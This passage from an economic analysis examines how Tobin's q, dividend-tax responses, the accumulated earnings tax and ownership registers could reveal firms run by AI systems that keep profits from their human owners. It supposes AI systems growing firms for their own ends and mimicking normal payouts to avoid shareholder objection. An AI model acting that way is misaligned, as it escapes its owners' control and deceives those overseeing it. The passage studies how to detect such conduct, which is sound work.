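The last column is a prediction, because Fuchs and colleagues didn't observe what firms did with the money. Their inference that firms short of cash will spend it is based partly on the 1988 study whose interpretation Kaplan and Zingales dispute. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may lack a credit score only because it doesn't buy on credit. Some companies told the press that they would use their refunds to expand.

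National figures don't help much in measuring the effect of the refunds. Nonfinancial corporations' capital spending and dividends both rose in the first quarter of 2026, but the Treasury made its first payments in May, so companies could only have been spending in anticipation. By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were together spending about $96 billion more than a year earlier, which would hide the effect of $56 billion in refunds spread across thousands of small importers. The refunds are also a less pure windfall than the lawsuit payments, because the ruling that produced them struck down the tariffs. Unless other tariffs took their place, importing became more profitable and marginal q rose.

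For AI-run firms, a comparison within the same industry would be more useful. The difference would be meaningful if AI-run and human-run importers of similar size and q received similar refunds, and only the AI-run ones kept the money and expanded. This comparison would require data on which firms AI systems run, which the shipping records and credit scores that Fuchs and colleagues used don't contain.

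### An AI-run firm under the test

Suppose a listed firm's AI systems aim to make it as large as possible. While its projects earn more than shareholders could get elsewhere, its q will be above one and it will make almost the same choices as a firm that serves its shareholders, because both should reinvest. Their choices differ clearly only when good projects run out and the shareholders' firm begins paying out. Until then, the AI-run firm can grow for years without failing either test.

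The AI-run firm might expand faster than its q justifies because it is willing to bear the adjustment costs. To detect this, an analyst would need to know c, which measures how steeply those costs rise with investment. Erickson and Whited argue that regressions can't identify c, because many different cost functions fit the same equation.

Market value also depends on whether investors expect to be paid. Suppose a firm has $100 million of capital and earns $20 million a year after tax and depreciation, and investors want a return of 10%. If they expect to collect all the profit, the firm is worth $200 million and its q is 2. If they see only a 30% chance of getting money out, they will pay about $60 million, and its q is 0.6. This is the same q as a firm with bad data centres, but this firm's 20% return on capital is twice what investors require. High profits with a low q are therefore a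 more specific sign of AI-controlled accumulation than a low q alone.

A low q is a weak sign of AI control. Investors may expect profits to fall, as they would at a company whose chips will soon be out of date, or they may distrust a founder who controls the votes. An AI-controlled firm can also keep a high q and pass the test if shareholders don't notice that they have lost control. Its share price can stay high with no dividend in sight as long as each shareholder expects to sell to another.

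A wasteful AI-run firm is easier to detect, but the test can't distinguish it from a firm run by an empire-building human. If its q is 0.6, a buyer could in principle take it over for 60 cents per dollar of assets, stop the expansion and pay out the cash. A takeover would show that humans could still get the money out. If no takeover happens, that proves little, because special voting shares protect many human managers from bidders too.

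Tobin's q and cash flow can reveal investment that loses money for shareholders, but not whether shareholders could have stopped it or whether they will ever receive the profits from investment that succeeds.

Most of today's small AI-operated businesses have no share price, and so no q. An analyst could use the average q of listed companies in the same industry, but this assumes that the firm's prospects resemble theirs. Kaplan and Zingales checked their results with an Euler equation, which doesn't need a market value. It compares a firm's investment in successive years to test whether the firm could have gained by moving some of it from one year to the next. An analyst could apply it to a private company that was willing to share several years of detailed accounts.

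## What payout responses to tax changes show about owner control

A change in the dividend tax is a more direct test than Tobin's q of whether shareholders can get money out of a firm. Shareholders pay this tax, so cutting it leaves the firm's customers, costs and machines unchanged. If the firm pays out more anyway, whoever sets the dividend probably cares what shareholders keep after tax. If AI systems set the dividend and give no weight to shareholders' taxes, it should not change.

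When a firm's payout responds to its owners' tax rate, that is good evidence that the owners, or people acting for them, control the payout. The lack of a response is much weaker evidence that they don't, because payouts at many firms under complete human control don't respond either.

### Why owners leave profit in the firm

Suppose the sole owner of a company can take out $100 of profit now and pay 30% dividend tax, or leave it in the company for 20 years. The money earns 8% a year in either place, but outside the company the owner also pays 30% tax on each year's return, leaving 5.6%.

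Taken out now: 100 × 0.7 × 1.056²⁰ ≈ $208

Taken out after 20 years: 100 × 1.08²⁰ × 0.7 ≈ $326

The dividend tax multiplies both results by 0.7, so postponing the tax does not by itself save money. The extra $118 comes from not paying personal tax on returns while the money is inside the company. If the dividend tax rate fell to 20% before the payout, the owner would receive $373.

Economists have two standard theories of how a dividend tax affects firms. In the "old view", firms sell new shares to pay for new projects, so the tax raises the cost of investment and firms invest less. In the "new view", firms invest their own profit. The tax takes the same share of a dividend today as of the larger dividend that the investment later makes possible, so neither investment nor payouts should change. The evidence fits neither theory well, because payouts often change a great deal while investment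 stays the same.

### The American tax cut of 2003

In 2003 the United States cut its top tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The 2003 Dividend Tax Cut Did Nothing to Help the Real Economy*. *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior* (Chetty and Saez, 2004) compares the six quarters before the cut with the six quarters after for a constant number of listed companies, excluding banks and utilities.

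| Companies per quarter that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Started a regular dividend | 4.3 | 29 |
| Raised a regular dividend by 20% or more | 19 | 50 |
| Paid a one-off special dividend | 7 | 18 |

Regular dividends rose by about $5 billion a quarter, or 20%. Microsoft paid its first regular dividend in 2003 and in 2004 announced a $32 billion special dividend, far more than any US company had ever paid at once.

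Chetty and Saez had good reason to attribute the rise in dividends to the tax cut. Companies whose largest institutional shareholder was untaxed, such as a pension fund, started paying dividends no more often than before. Among the rest, the rate of new dividends rose fivefold. Canadian companies, few of whose owners paid US tax, showed no such surge. More than a quarter of the companies that started paying dividends mentioned the tax cut in their announcements.

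The response also depended on what executives stood to gain. Chetty and Saez ranked companies by the largest shareholding of any executive. In each year after the reform, 9.5% of the companies in the top fifth that had not been paying dividends started to do so, compared with 3.5% in the bottom fifth. Stock options had the opposite effect. A dividend lowers the share price but not the fixed price at which an option lets its holder buy shares, so executives with many options lose when their company pays out. Among companies whose executives held few shares and many options, 1.6% started a dividend in the six quarters after the reform, compared with 11.4% where executives held many shares and few options.

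In *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, Yagan (2015) tested whether the dividend tax cut also raised investment. He used corporate tax returns from 1996 to 2008 to compare ordinary corporations with S-corporations, whose owners pay tax on profit as the company earns it and owe no dividend tax. He found no change in investment or employees' pay. In an earlier draft, the upper bound for the effect on investment was 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny.

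### France's tax rise and tax cut

The best evidence on private companies comes from France, which raised the top tax rate on dividends from 36.5% to 40.2% in 2013 and cut it to 30% in 2018. In *Follow the money!*, Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2024) linked French households' tax returns to those of the companies they owned, using a register in which companies name every shareholder with at least 10%. They studied companies in which individuals with large stakes held half or more of the capital and at least one of those individuals was rich enough to owe wealth tax. They compared these with independent companies that had no such individual.

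| Companies controlled by individuals, relative to the comparison group | 2013 tax rise | 2018 tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | −25% | +38% |
| Investment | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Where the money went or came from | Mostly cash and other financial assets kept in the firm | Cash and other financial assets kept in the firm |

Companies with one or two owners accounted for most of the change in dividends, while listed companies' dividends hardly changed. In the national accounts, the dividends that households received fell by €13.6 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, after the 2013 tax rise. An analyst who didn't know about the tax rise would have seen a sudden drop in payouts with no loss of business to explain it.

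The French companies behaved as predicted earlier for companies that retain earnings for tax reasons. Their investment did not change, which distinguishes them from companies accumulating capital under AI control, unless the AI systems are saving cash for later.

Bach and colleagues also found that small companies' profits gradually fell after the tax rise. They suspect that some owners began charging personal spending to the company, a form of payout that dividend statistics do not include. They cite research that found a similar pattern in closely held Norwegian firms. The fall in profits disappears when larger companies count for more in the average, so it probably matters little for national totals.

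To compare reforms of different sizes, economists divide the percentage change in dividends by the percentage change in what shareholders keep of each dollar after tax. The French tax rise of 2013 cut that amount by about 6% and dividends fell 25%, a ratio of roughly 4. For the 2018 reform, the same calculation gives about 2.4, although Bach and colleagues report 2.8. In the United States, the average tax rate on dividends fell from 29% to 17%, so shareholders kept 17% more. Dividends rose 20%, a ratio of only about 1.2. The American companies were listed and mostly had scattered shareholders, who can't simply decide to pay themselves dividends.

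### A retracted finding

*Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital* (Boissel and Matray, 2022), another study of the French reform, reported that companies facing a threefold rise in dividend tax cut their payouts and invested more. This pattern is much closer to AI-controlled accumulation. If the finding were right, a tax on human owners could by itself produce high saving, high investment and low dividends.

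The *American Economic Review* retracted *Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital* in July 2023. Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023) describes the main problem, a line of code that divided two of the estimates in the investment graph by 1.8. According to the retraction notice, the line's origin could not be traced. In a comment with the same title as the article, Bach and three colleagues removed the line and found that investment at the affected companies had already been on a different path before the tax rose. Some of the control variables also turned out to be measures of past investment, the outcome the study was trying to explain. Without them, there was no clear evidence that investment had risen.

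Matray told Retraction Watch that the retraction was not his decision, that he had made the alterations in good faith and that his conclusions stand. He pointed out that his critics had a competing working paper on related reforms. That is a fair point about their motives, but Yagan reached the same result as the critics using American data, as did a study of a 2006 Swedish reform that Bach and colleagues cite. The safer conclusion is that dividend taxes change where owners keep their money but have little effect on how much their companies invest.

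### Payouts that move before the tax does

Owners who know that a tax rise is coming can take their money out early. Suppose a company normally pays $30 million a year in dividends, but pays $50 million in the year before a tax rise and $10 million in the year after. Its dividends fall by 80% from one year to the next, although it has paid the usual $60 million over the two years.

From 2006, Norway taxed individuals at 28% on dividends and capital gains above a risk-free return. Most dividends had been free of personal tax for years before that. The government announced the change well in advance, and companies paid out heavily before the deadline and very little after it. Dividends between companies remained largely exempt, so owners could also move their shares into a holding company and leave the money there untaxed.

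American companies that paid dividends early in late 2012 had the same motive. In France, Bach and colleagues found only a slight rise in payouts in 2012. Companies had less chance to delay dividends ahead of the American tax cut of 2003, because nobody seriously discussed it until the last days of 2002 and Congress backdated it to January 2003. Chetty and Saez found no dip in dividends before the cut.

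Retiming payouts makes the long-run effect of a tax hard to measure, but it is useful evidence about who controls a company. A company that pays a dividend early, in December, to avoid a January tax rise gains nothing for itself, so whoever made the decision was acting for the shareholders.

### The tax on buybacks

Since January 2023, listed US companies have paid a 1% tax on the shares they buy back, minus the new shares they issue. Their responses to this tax are weak evidence about owners, because the company pays it and the rate is the same whether its shareholders are pension funds or billionaires. The tax is also small. Meta bought back $26.26 billion of shares in 2025, so its tax was at most $263 million. Buybacks worldwide reached a record that year, though nobody knows how much higher they would have been without the tax.

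Buybacks complicate the dividend test because shareholders may respond to a dividend tax by taking their money through buybacks instead. Measured corporate saving would then rise, because a buyback appears in the accounts as money the firm kept. Chetty and Saez checked whether companies did the reverse after the 2003 dividend tax cut, replacing buybacks with dividends. They found that total payouts rose at companies that started paying dividends, which suggests that these companies weren't merely replacing buybacks.

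### Human-run firms that would fail the test

Many kinds of firm have no reason to respond to a tax on dividends, although people control them.

| Who sets the payout | Response to a change in dividend tax | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One or two taxable owners | Usually large | France, 2013 and 2018 |
| Executives with many shares | Often | United States, 2003 |
| Executives with many options and few shares | Seldom | United States, 2003 |
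| A firm whose main institutional owner is a pension fund | None | United States, 2003 |
| A firm whose owners mostly live abroad | None | Canada, 2003 |
| A firm that analysts expect to grow fast | None | United States, 2003 |
| AI systems indifferent to owners' taxes | None expected | No case yet |

Foundations that own companies belong with the pension funds, since most of them pay little or no tax on dividends. The row for fast-growing firms is the most problematic, because an AI-run firm that reinvests everything would probably be growing fast, and the human-run firms most like it also did not change their payouts in response to the 2003 tax cut.

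Some tax cuts get little response from companies of any kind. The US reform of 1986 cut the top rate on dividends from 50% to 28%. *Do Dividend Payments Respond to Taxes?*, an earlier paper by Chetty and Saez (2004), reports a temporary burst of special dividends but little increase in the number of companies paying regular ones. The explanations they suggest include that the 1986 law also cut the tax on interest, and that companies had unusually large amounts of cash before the 2003 tax cut.

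Even after a successful reform, one firm's failure to start a dividend is almost no evidence of AI control. In the group that responded most in 2003, firms whose executives had many shares and few options, 11.4% started a dividend and 88.6% did not. If an AI-controlled firm would certainly not start one, seeing no new dividend multiplies the odds of AI control by 1 ÷ 0.886, or about 1.13. Odds of 1 in 100 would rise to 1.13 in 100.

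Several firms provide more evidence than one. If 25 AI-run firms closely resembled that group and were equally likely to start a dividend, the probability that none would start one is 0.886²⁵, or about 5%. With 50 firms it is about 0.2%. This assumes that the firms decide independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same AI model.

A rise in payouts after a tax cut doesn't prove owner control either, because AI systems might copy other companies' responses to keep shareholders from objecting.

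### Founders who control the vote

The test also has trouble with companies in which a few people hold most of the power and most of the shareholders hold almost none. Meta is the clearest case. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns 13.4% of the company and holds 60.6% of the votes, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the ones that trade on the stock exchange carry one. If s is his share of the stock and everyone else has one-vote shares, his share of the votes is

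10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

which comes to 60.7% when s is 13.4%. He would lose his majority when s fell below 1/11, or 9.1%. Meta could therefore issue about 47% more ordinary shares before that happened. Gerut puts the amount it could have raised at about $700 billion.

Meta's buybacks helped raise Mark Zuckerberg's voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% by offsetting the shares that the company gives its employees. But buybacks use cash that Meta wants for data centres, and it has bought back no shares for four quarters. Its total payouts therefore fell steeply without any change in dividend tax. Zuckerberg chose this with his majority of the votes, so a human owner can produce a pattern that would look suspicious to anyone looking for AI-controlled accumulation.

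In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to give every shareholder one new nonvoting Class C share for each share they hold. Meta could then pay employees and raise capital with Class C shares without reducing Zuckerberg's control. He could sell a fifth of his Class C shares immediately, and the rest only if he sold or converted an equal number of his voting shares.

Mark Zuckerberg's personal taxes were one reason for Meta's plan to create a new class of shares. California was about to vote on a one-time tax of 5% of billionaires' net worth, and Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, puts his potential bill at $12 billion. Without the new class, paying the tax would have required him to sell some of the shares that give him control. He told directors that he might leave the state, and the negotiations became so tense that the committee handling them discussed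 resigning. Meta changed its share structure partly because of one man's expected tax bill, which is much stronger evidence of human control than a dividend could be.

Voters rejected the tax on November 3 by 52.9% to 47.1%, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The plan still has its other purpose, raising money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

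The other shareholders have few ways to object. Some have sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). They can also sell. Meta's shares rose after hours on its October results but closed 7% lower the next day, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, attributes to worry about data-centre spending. They can't outvote Zuckerberg, so they have no more power to compel a dividend than shareholders in an AI-controlled firm would have, though the cases differ in that Zuckerberg could order one at any time.

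Anthropic separates control from ownership even further. Its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Public investors get one vote per share and can never outvote the founders.

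A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Most of the directors who would decide on a dividend are therefore chosen by people who would not receive it or pay tax on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

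Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. If it continued to pay out nothing after a dividend tax cut, it would look like an extreme case of capital that no owner controls. But paying out nothing would be sensible for a company with roughly $800 billion of computing to pay for, and seven people and an all-human board of trustees could change the policy.

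### The accumulated earnings tax

The US accumulated earnings tax charges a company 20% on profit that it keeps so that its shareholders can avoid tax on dividends. A company that keeps more than the "reasonable needs of the business" is presumed to have this purpose unless it proves otherwise. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without justifying it. They can justify more by citing working capital, debts or future projects, but they must have specific and feasible plans for the projects.

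Suppose the invented firm from the first section, which keeps $50 million of its profit, can justify keeping only $35 million. It would owe a 20% tax on the other $15 million, or $3 million.

Examiners can apply this test without a share price or an estimate of q. They read the company's minutes and budgets and ask what the retained profit is for. With an AI-run firm, they could also ask for the records of how its systems decided to keep the profit, and would learn far more from those than from the national accounts.

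But the law targets idle money. A firm that puts every dollar into data centres for paying customers has a business need for all of it and owes no penalty, however long its shareholders go without a dividend. A firm that hoards cash might owe the penalty, but if its AI systems kept the money for their own projects, it could truthfully argue that it wasn't trying to save its shareholders tax. The penalty goes to the government and gives shareholders no right to a dividend, so an AI-controlled firm could pay 20% and keep the other 80%.

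### Comparing firms with known owners

The payout test is most informative when it compares AI-run firms with human-run firms that have the same kind of owner. The analyst would have to classify the firms before anyone announced the tax change, and match them on size, industry, cash, expected growth and whether they already paid dividends. Payouts should include buybacks, and the comparison should cover several years before and after the change so that dividends firms merely paid earlier or later cancel out.

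The invented results below show the changes in payouts after a tax cut.

| | Taxable owners | Untaxed owners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run firms | +38% | 0% | 38 points |
| AI-run firms | +5% | −3% | 8 points |

Subtracting the untaxed column removes the effect of anything else that happened to AI-run firms that year, such as a rush to buy chips. The tax cut raised payouts by 38 points at human-run firms with taxable owners, but by only 8 points at AI-run firms with taxable owners. That 30-point gap would be a warning sign if each group had enough firms.

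Even if payouts at AI-run companies did not respond to tax changes, the owners could still be in control. People who hand a company over to AI systems may be those who don't need its money and would leave it there at any tax rate. To rule this out, an analyst would need to find owners who had asked for a payout and learn whether they got it.

No country yet has the data to compare how AI-run and human-run firms change their payouts after a tax change. The United States last made a large change to its dividend tax in 2013, before any AI system could run a company. France's register identifies large shareholders and links them to their tax returns, but it does not record whether people or AI systems run the firms.

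## Assigning undistributed profits to households

Statisticians in most countries cannot look up who owns each company, but they still estimate who receives corporate profit, including the part that firms keep. They publish these estimates in distributional accounts, which divide national income or wealth among groups of households so that the parts add up to the national total. The usual method assigns every dollar of profit to somebody, so a search of these accounts for profit that reaches no human being would find nothing.

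### From tax returns to retained profit

Shareholders don't report retained profit on their tax returns, because they haven't received it. Statisticians have to infer each person's part from the income that does appear there. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2019), in *Distributional National Accounts*, document the best-known US procedure, which they first published in 2018. For retained profit it works roughly like this:

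1. Take the dividends and realised capital gains (gains from selling assets) on each tax return.
2. Use them to estimate the value of each person's shares, and scale the estimates until they add up to the household total in the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts.
3. Use surveys to estimate what people own through pensions.
4. Divide total corporate profit, both paid out and retained, by the total value of the shares. The result is a single rate of profit for all shares.
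5. Multiply each person's shares by that rate.

If R is all retained profit, E is the value of all shares and Eᵢ is the value of one person's shares, that person receives

R × Eᵢ ÷ E

If companies retain $600 billion in a year, someone who owns a millionth of all shares is assigned $600,000 of it in the accounts, even if the companies she invested in paid out everything they earned.

The current version of the method, described in *Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2026), bases half of a person's estimated shareholding on dividends and half on a smoothed measure of capital gains. It raises the estimates for the 400 richest Americans to match the *Forbes* list, because very rich people often hold shares that pay no dividends and seldom sell them.

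### A different rule for the same profit

*Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter 2019) starts from the same tax returns and finds much less inequality. It estimates that the top 1% received 13.1% of US income in 2014, compared with 16.7% in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate and 21.5% in an older series from tax returns.

Their 2019 method allocated half of retained profit in proportion to dividends, according to Piketty and colleagues. In the version they published in 2024, for shares that people own directly, they assign three-quarters in proportion to dividends and one-quarter in proportion to capital gains. The heavier weight on dividends changes the trend more than the level. The top 1% received about 45% of dividends in both 1962 and 2019, but their part of capital gains rose from 33% to 46%. Equal weights would therefore raise their part of retained profit from about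 39% to 46%, while the three-quarters rule would raise it only from 42% to 46%. (This leaves out pensions and the *Forbes* adjustment.)

The next table compares the two methods for 2019. It includes two kinds of business income that owners don't pay tax on, because tax write-offs for their equipment and buildings exceed the real loss in value.

| Income in 2019 | Size, % of national income | Part going to the top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | Part going to the top 1%, Auten and Splinter's 2024 version | Effect on the top 1%'s share of all income, points |
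|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained profit of ordinary corporations | 3.1 | 33% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Untaxed income of S-corporations | 1.7 | 56% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Partnerships' extra write-offs | 2.2 | 65% | 11% | 1.2 |
| **All national income** | **100** | **19.0%** | **13.8%** | **5.2** |

Ordinary retained profit accounts for only 0.2 points of the 5.2-point gap. The larger differences come from partnerships, tax evasion and sales taxes. These figures come from one side of the dispute, but Piketty and colleagues accept that the treatment of retained profit can be "a legitimate subject of disagreement" given the available data. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, don't take a side. They point out that the tax system doesn't link this income to particular people, so anyone who allocates it has to make debatable assumptions.

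The dividend rule assigns the least retained profit to the owners who should get the most, because companies that keep most of their profit pay small dividends. Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg had a claim on about $16 billion of pre-tax profit in 2019. Their companies paid no dividends and they sold few shares, so Auten and Splinter's 2024 method assigns them almost none of the retained part. That profit stays in the national total, but the method assigns it to people who own dividend-paying shares. The same would happen to the profit of an AI-controlled firm that never paid a dividend.

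### Wealth accounts that start from surveys

The Federal Reserve divides up household wealth instead of income. *The Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* (Batty, Bricker and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fed's quarterly estimates, which go back to 1989. The Financial Accounts provide total household wealth each quarter, and the Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years, shows how it is distributed among households. If the survey found that the top 1% owned half of all the shares households reported, and the total value of household shares was $50 trillion, the Fed would assign $25 trillion to the top 1%. The European Central Bank's distributional wealth accounts do much the same for the euro area by fitting a household survey to the totals in the national accounts.

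The share total is partly a residual, because the Financial Accounts subtract the holdings of pension funds, foreigners and other sectors and assign the remaining stock to households. Stock with an unknown holder is therefore counted as household property before the survey is used.

Retained profit affects wealth accounts only if it raises the value of a company's shares. An ownerless firm has no shares to value, so it could be missing from these accounts. The income accounts would still include its profit but assign it to households that don't own the firm.

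### Profit that belongs to nobody

*Towards a System of Distributional National Accounts* (Alvaredo, Chancel and colleagues, 2020) describes its method as distributing all national income and wealth among all individual residents. The accounts therefore have no category for profit that reaches no resident.

Suppose companies retain 100 in profits, including 10 retained by an ownerless firm. The top 1% of households own half of the other companies, and everyone else owns the other half.

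| | What they own | What the accounts publish |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 45 | 50 |
| Other households | 45 | 50 |
| Nobody | 10 | no such line |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

A statistician using tax returns would correctly find that the top 1% own half of the shares, and would then assign them half of the full 100 in retained profit, including the ownerless firm's 10. The accounts would balance, with all 100 assigned to households. If the ownerless firm's profit then grew from 10 to 110, total retained profit would be 200, and the top 1% and everyone else would each be assigned 100. Households' published profits would have doubled, although no household owned a dollar more.

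National figures would show this as rising inequality among people. If Y is national income and S is the added ownerless profit, the top 1%'s new share is

(old share × Y + s × S) ÷ (Y + S)

where s is the part of S that statisticians assign to the top 1%. Ownerless profit equal to 1% of national income would have been about $185 billion in 2019, close to the Federal Reserve's discrepancy for nonfinancial corporations in 2025. With the 2019 figures from the earlier table, it would raise the top 1%'s share by 0.14 points under either method. Nobody would notice a change that small when the two methods disagree by 5.2 points, and anyone who did would probably conclude that rich people had become slightly richer.

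Existing accounts already assign people income that they don't own. Nonprofit organisations have no owners, but Piketty and colleagues need their totals to match national income, so they assign nonprofits' income to individuals in proportion to disposable income. This assigns part of a university's investment income to people with no connection to the university. Piketty and colleagues criticise the rival method for assigning part of Amazon's profit to Illinois state-school teachers because they have been promised pensions, even if their pension scheme owns no shares.

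Foreign owners create a similar problem. US national income excludes profit that American companies retain on behalf of foreigners with large stakes, but includes profit retained for foreigners with stakes below 10%, so statisticians divide that profit among US residents. When Piketty and colleagues test other ways of allocating partnerships' untaxed income, they leave out the foreign part because including it would require further adjustments to keep matching national income. They expect it to be small, which is reasonable for partnerships today. But a method that must divide all of national income among US residents can't be used to detect income that belongs to anyone else.

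### Counting owners from registers

The alternative is to start with companies and look up who owns them. This is possible in Norway, where the shareholder register gives details of share ownership that don't depend on tax returns, according to IESE Business School. In *Accounting for Business Income in Measuring Top Income Shares*, Alstadsæter, Jacob and colleagues (2016) traced Norwegian ownership through layers of holding companies and assigned each company's profit to the people who ultimately owned it, in the year the company earned it.

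Dividends can be a very poor guide to owners' income. After Norway began taxing dividends, owners left more profit in their companies, and counting that profit as their income more than doubled the top 0.1%'s income share in some years. Most of the effect came from majority owners of closely held firms, who often owned them through other companies. Alstadsæter and colleagues also tried inferring retained profit from dividends, as most US estimates partly do, but the method performed poorly.

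Norway's register was a way to measure inequality, but the same data could show how much profit has no known owner. Statisticians would add up the retained profit that each kind of owner can claim and subtract it from the national total:

unassigned = R − (H + P + F + G + N)

Here H is the part belonging to people, directly or through companies they own, P to pension funds, F to foreigners, G to governments and N to nonprofits. They would publish the remainder instead of spreading it over these groups. The table applies this to the example, adding more kinds of owners and some poor records.

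| Owner | Retained profit that registers can trace |
|---|---|
| Households | 45 |
| Pension funds | 15 |
| Foreigners | 20 |
| Governments | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 4 |
| **Unassigned** | **13** |
| **Total** | **100** |

The ownerless firm accounts for 10 of the 13, and lost or incomplete records account for the other 3. Statisticians could still divide the pension funds' 15 among their members in a later step, since the members have a claim on it.

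Real remainders would be large even without AI. Piketty and colleagues cite Cooper and colleagues, who traced the ordinary business income of US partnerships in 2011. About 68% went directly to individuals and 11% to partners nobody could identify. Michael Love later found that the unidentified partners were mostly foreign corporations in tax havens, which may in turn belong to American pension funds, nonprofits, individuals or foreigners. The 11% remainder is larger than the 10% that belongs to the ownerless firm in the example, and it probably arose because ordinary people and institutions used offshore companies.

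Other mistakes would add to it:

| Why profit has no recorded owner | Example |
|---|---|
| The register omits small owners | French companies name only shareholders with at least 10% |
| A bank or broker holds the shares for a client | The register lists the bank |
| Registers and national accounts measure profit differently | US partnerships' write-offs exceeded the national accounts' depreciation by $411 billion in 2019 |
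| Owners hide income, and statisticians add an estimate of it | The US allowance for all kinds of income was 4.6% of national income in 2019 |
| Shares change hands during the year | The register shows only the owners at year-end |

Other errors shrink the unassigned remainder. If two registers list the same shares, statisticians count the profit twice, which could reduce the remainder to zero even while an ownerless firm keeps growing.

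The level of the remainder would therefore not be very informative, but changes in it could be if the rules for registers stayed the same. The remainder would also be much easier to investigate than the Federal Reserve's discrepancy, because most of it would be linked to named companies. An analyst could list the firms with no traceable owner, rank them by how fast their capital was growing, and ask the largest ones who owned them. Errors from hidden income are not linked to any company, so it would help to report them on a separate line.

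Even a complete register would not reveal AI-controlled firms that humans own on paper, because statisticians would assign those firms' profits to the human owners and have none left over.

Researchers can't yet make this calculation for the United States. Even those with access to confidential tax data generally can't link ordinary corporations to their shareholders, according to Piketty and colleagues, who call for a register connecting every US business to its ultimate owners. Researchers already use such links in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. In the United States, Balkir and colleagues have made a start by matching people on the *Forbes* list to the businesses they own.

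### Why a dollar of AI profit adds 1.6 cents of spending

Household ownership shares also affect forecasts of AI's economic effects. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates how much more people spend when investors capitalise an additional dollar of expected AI profit, raising share values by a dollar.

The estimate combines two sets of Federal Reserve figures. In the third quarter of 2025, the wealthiest 1% of households held 50.2% of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households owned, and the next 9% held 37.2%. The top tenth therefore held 87.4%, and everyone else held 12.6%. Separately, Federal Reserve economists estimate that people in the top fifth by income spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, and that other people spend 7.5 cents. The average, weighted by ownership, is

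0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 ≈ 1.64 cents

The answer depends heavily on who owns the shares. If the top tenth held only a tenth of them, the same spending rates would give 6.8 cents.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **AI profits have typical owners.** People own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general, though founders and employees probably hold unusually large stakes.
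- **Two different groups behave alike.** The ownership figures rank people by wealth and the spending figures by income. A retired person with many shares and a modest income belongs in the top group for one and the bottom group for the other.
- **Past spending habits continue.** People treat gains from AI shares like earlier gains in wealth, even if they expect AI to cost them their jobs.
- **American households own everything.** The weights 0.874 and 0.126 add up to 1, so none of the dollar goes to foreigners, governments or ownerless firms.

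The last assumption conflicts with the same paper's main model, in which Bayraktar assumes that only 45% of the profit from automation reaches American households, because firms may keep some of it and managers, suppliers or foreign investors may get the rest. Applying that share would reduce the estimate from 1.6 cents to about 0.7. The paper's low and high alternatives, 15% and 75%, would give 0.2 and 1.2 cents.

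Bayraktar uses the 1.6 cents to judge whether AI is currently helping or hurting households. He adds 0.5 cents for wage gains spread across the workforce and subtracts 2.5 cents for the wages of exposed workers. The result is about −0.4 cents, close to the boundary between the two outcomes. Both wage figures are illustrative rather than measured, and his plausible range runs from −1.9 to +1.6 cents. If only 45% of the profit reached American households, the central result would be −1.3 cents.

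Profit inside an ownerless firm would add nothing through this channel, because no household owns stock in the firm that could rise in value. If a tenth of all AI profit went to such firms, the estimate would fall from 1.64 to 1.48 cents. An economist relying on published ownership shares would have no reason to make that correction, because those shares always add up to 100%.

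## Private firms and offshore profits

A company with no visible owner usually does have one, which may be a family that publishes no accounts, or a parent company or rich person in another country. Profit can accumulate in such a company for decades even though the owner could withdraw it at any time. Saving data alone cannot distinguish it from a company that no human can take money out of.

### Why private firms keep their profit

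Tax is one reason to leave money in a private company, as the French and Norwegian reforms showed. Another is control, because a family that pays for a new factory with retained profit does not have to sell shares and give up some of its votes. Private shares are also hard to sell, so a company may hold cash in case a relative wants to sell or the heirs owe inheritance tax.

Families often put a holding company between themselves and the business. Suppose a family's factory earns $100 million after tax and pays $60 million to the holding company, which pays the family $5 million and invests the rest in shares. An analyst who looked only at the factory would see a generous 60% payout, but the two companies together saved $95 million. The factory's dividend is weak evidence of human control, because most of it never reached a human. An AI-run factory could pay the same $60 million to a holding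 company run by the same AI systems.

Owners of an S-corporation gain less by delaying payouts, because they owe personal tax on its profit in the year the company earns it. If the company earns $10 million and their tax rate is 30%, they owe $3 million even if it pays them nothing. The company will normally pay them at least that much, and they can take the other $7 million later without further tax. It therefore keeps profit mainly for business reasons, such as repaying a bank or expanding. If AI systems stopped all payouts from an S-corporation, its owners would owe tax without receiving cash from the firm to pay it, so they would probably find out quickly whether they could compel a payout.

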